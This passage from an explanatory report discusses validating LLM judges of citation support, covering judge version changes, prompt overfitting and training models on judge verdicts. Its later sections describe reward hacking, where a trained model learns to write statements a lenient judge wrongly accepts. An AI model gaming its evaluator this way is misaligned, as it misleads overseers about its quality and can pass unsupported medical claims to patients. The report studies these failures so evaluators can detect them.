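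Checking constantly with an ordinary significance test makes false alarms more likely. When Li repeated such a test after every frozen item, it raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. An evaluator should either decide in advance when to test or, as Li did, use a method designed for continuous monitoring.

A newer model isn't predictably stricter or better. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models rate the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a small test set, but on a larger one the difference was much smaller and uncertain. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written reasons were specific to each proposal. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of its scores, and the problem didn't appear when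 the same model reviewed code. The model version, prompt and material therefore need testing together.

Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 test calls before switching to a new version of the judge, and their advice depends on how the scores change. If the new version is only stricter or more lenient overall, the evaluator can adjust the threshold. If it ranks the items differently, the evaluator has to rescore everything or keep the old version. If it gives nearly everything the same score, the evaluator shouldn't use it. They tested ratings of quality, not support, but the same distinctions apply to a citation judge that gives scores. If a judge gives only labels, the evaluator can list the pairs whose verdicts changed and recalculate both error rates.

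The frozen set can't show how the judge handles new kinds of answers. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) validated a judge on answers from several models, then replaced one of those models, Claude Sonnet 5, with the newly released Sonnet 5.5. It then compared the judge's labels with human labels on 21 of the new model's answers. This was the right step, but 21 answers are too few to reveal a moderate problem. Even if a judge agreed with people on all 21, its true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 13%.

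The same study shows why new samples need enough bad cases. On one measure, its judge matched the researchers on 102 of 105 answers, but it called all 105 faithful, including the three that the researchers considered inaccurate.

The hidden labels protect against tuning the judge to the test. Suppose an evaluator tries 22 prompts on 60 pairs, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 85%. If their errors are independent, the best prompt will score about 93% by luck. *ATTRICITE* (2026) describes this risk for a model that finds the right paper to cite. Its developers used 60 examples to choose the best of 22 saved versions, then based their performance claims on a separate test set.

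The ranking of prompts can reverse on different claims. Goo and colleagues compared two AttrScore prompts on 208 claims, and the one they chose had the higher kappa (0.46 against 0.33). On 802 other claims, it had the lower kappa (0.38 against 0.57). They had chosen it mainly because it rejected few good citations, and that advantage held on the other claims. Once an evaluator has used hidden labels to choose between prompts, those labels are no longer a fair test of the chosen prompt, so physicians need to label new pairs.

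### Training a system on the judge's verdicts

Developers can also use a judge's verdicts to train the model that writes the answers. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a research agent trained partly this way. A judge gave each cited claim 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. It also checked whether the cited text was relevant, and the training reward combined both results with a score for valid citations. The agent could therefore earn much of the reward by citing a relevant source that supported only half of a claim.

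Training a model to pass the judge makes the statements the judge accepts more common, including unsupported ones it accepts by mistake. If writing a plausible statement on the source's topic is easier than finding real evidence, and the judge accepts such statements, the model will learn to write them. Selection has a similar effect. If software rewrites each rejected statement until it passes, every attempt gives the judge another chance to accept an unsupported statement, just as each extra source does.

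Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observed this with medical questions. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write answers that met a checklist for each question. GPT-4o-mini judged which items each answer met during training, and a panel of three stronger models checked its judgments afterwards. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising, while the panel's improved much less and then leveled off. Early in training, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the items GPT-4o-mini had newly credited, and by the end it rejected 65%.

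GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the panel on 83% of checklist items before training, which would be a respectable result in many validations. GPT-OSS-120B had agreed on 92% and was much harder to exploit. When it supervised the training, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of newly credited items, with no upward trend.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions across the medical and science questions. In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, the answer met only part of a requirement. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer had not stated, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. A citation judge can make all three mistakes, for example by accepting a source that gives a drug but not its dose. However, Mahmoud and colleagues tested checklists instead of citations and used a panel of models, so the percentages may not apply to physicians' judgments of sources.

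Even with a better judge, the reward may leave out things that matter. In the medical training supervised by GPT-OSS-120B, judges preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when they had the checklist, but the same judges preferred the untrained model's on 78% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but longer and less accurate. Training on citation support alone could instead produce answers that repeat safe sentences from a source and leave out advice the patient needs.

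The balance between the judge's two errors also affects what the model learns. Leung and colleagues warn that a lenient judge rewards bad citations, while a strict one may teach a model to hedge too much or cite too little. They recommend focusing on reducing false alarms, because the judges in their test rejected most planted errors. That seems risky if the judge will be used for training, because no model in their test had been trained to produce statements that the judges would accept.

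The original validation no longer applies to the trained system, because training has changed which unsupported statements it produces. The frozen set contains only older statements, so testing the judge on it can't detect this change. A second judge may help, but it may have the same weaknesses. Physicians therefore need to label a random sample of the trained system's statements, including many that the judge accepted.

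Suppose the judge accepted 75% of statements before training and 95% afterwards, an apparent gain of 20 percentage points. If physicians find that 10% of the accepted statements were unsupported before training and 25% afterwards, the share of all statements that were both accepted and supported rose only from 67.5% to about 71%. The developer can add the wrongly accepted statements that physicians found to the judge's prompt as examples and train again, but physicians will then have to label the next version's answers too.
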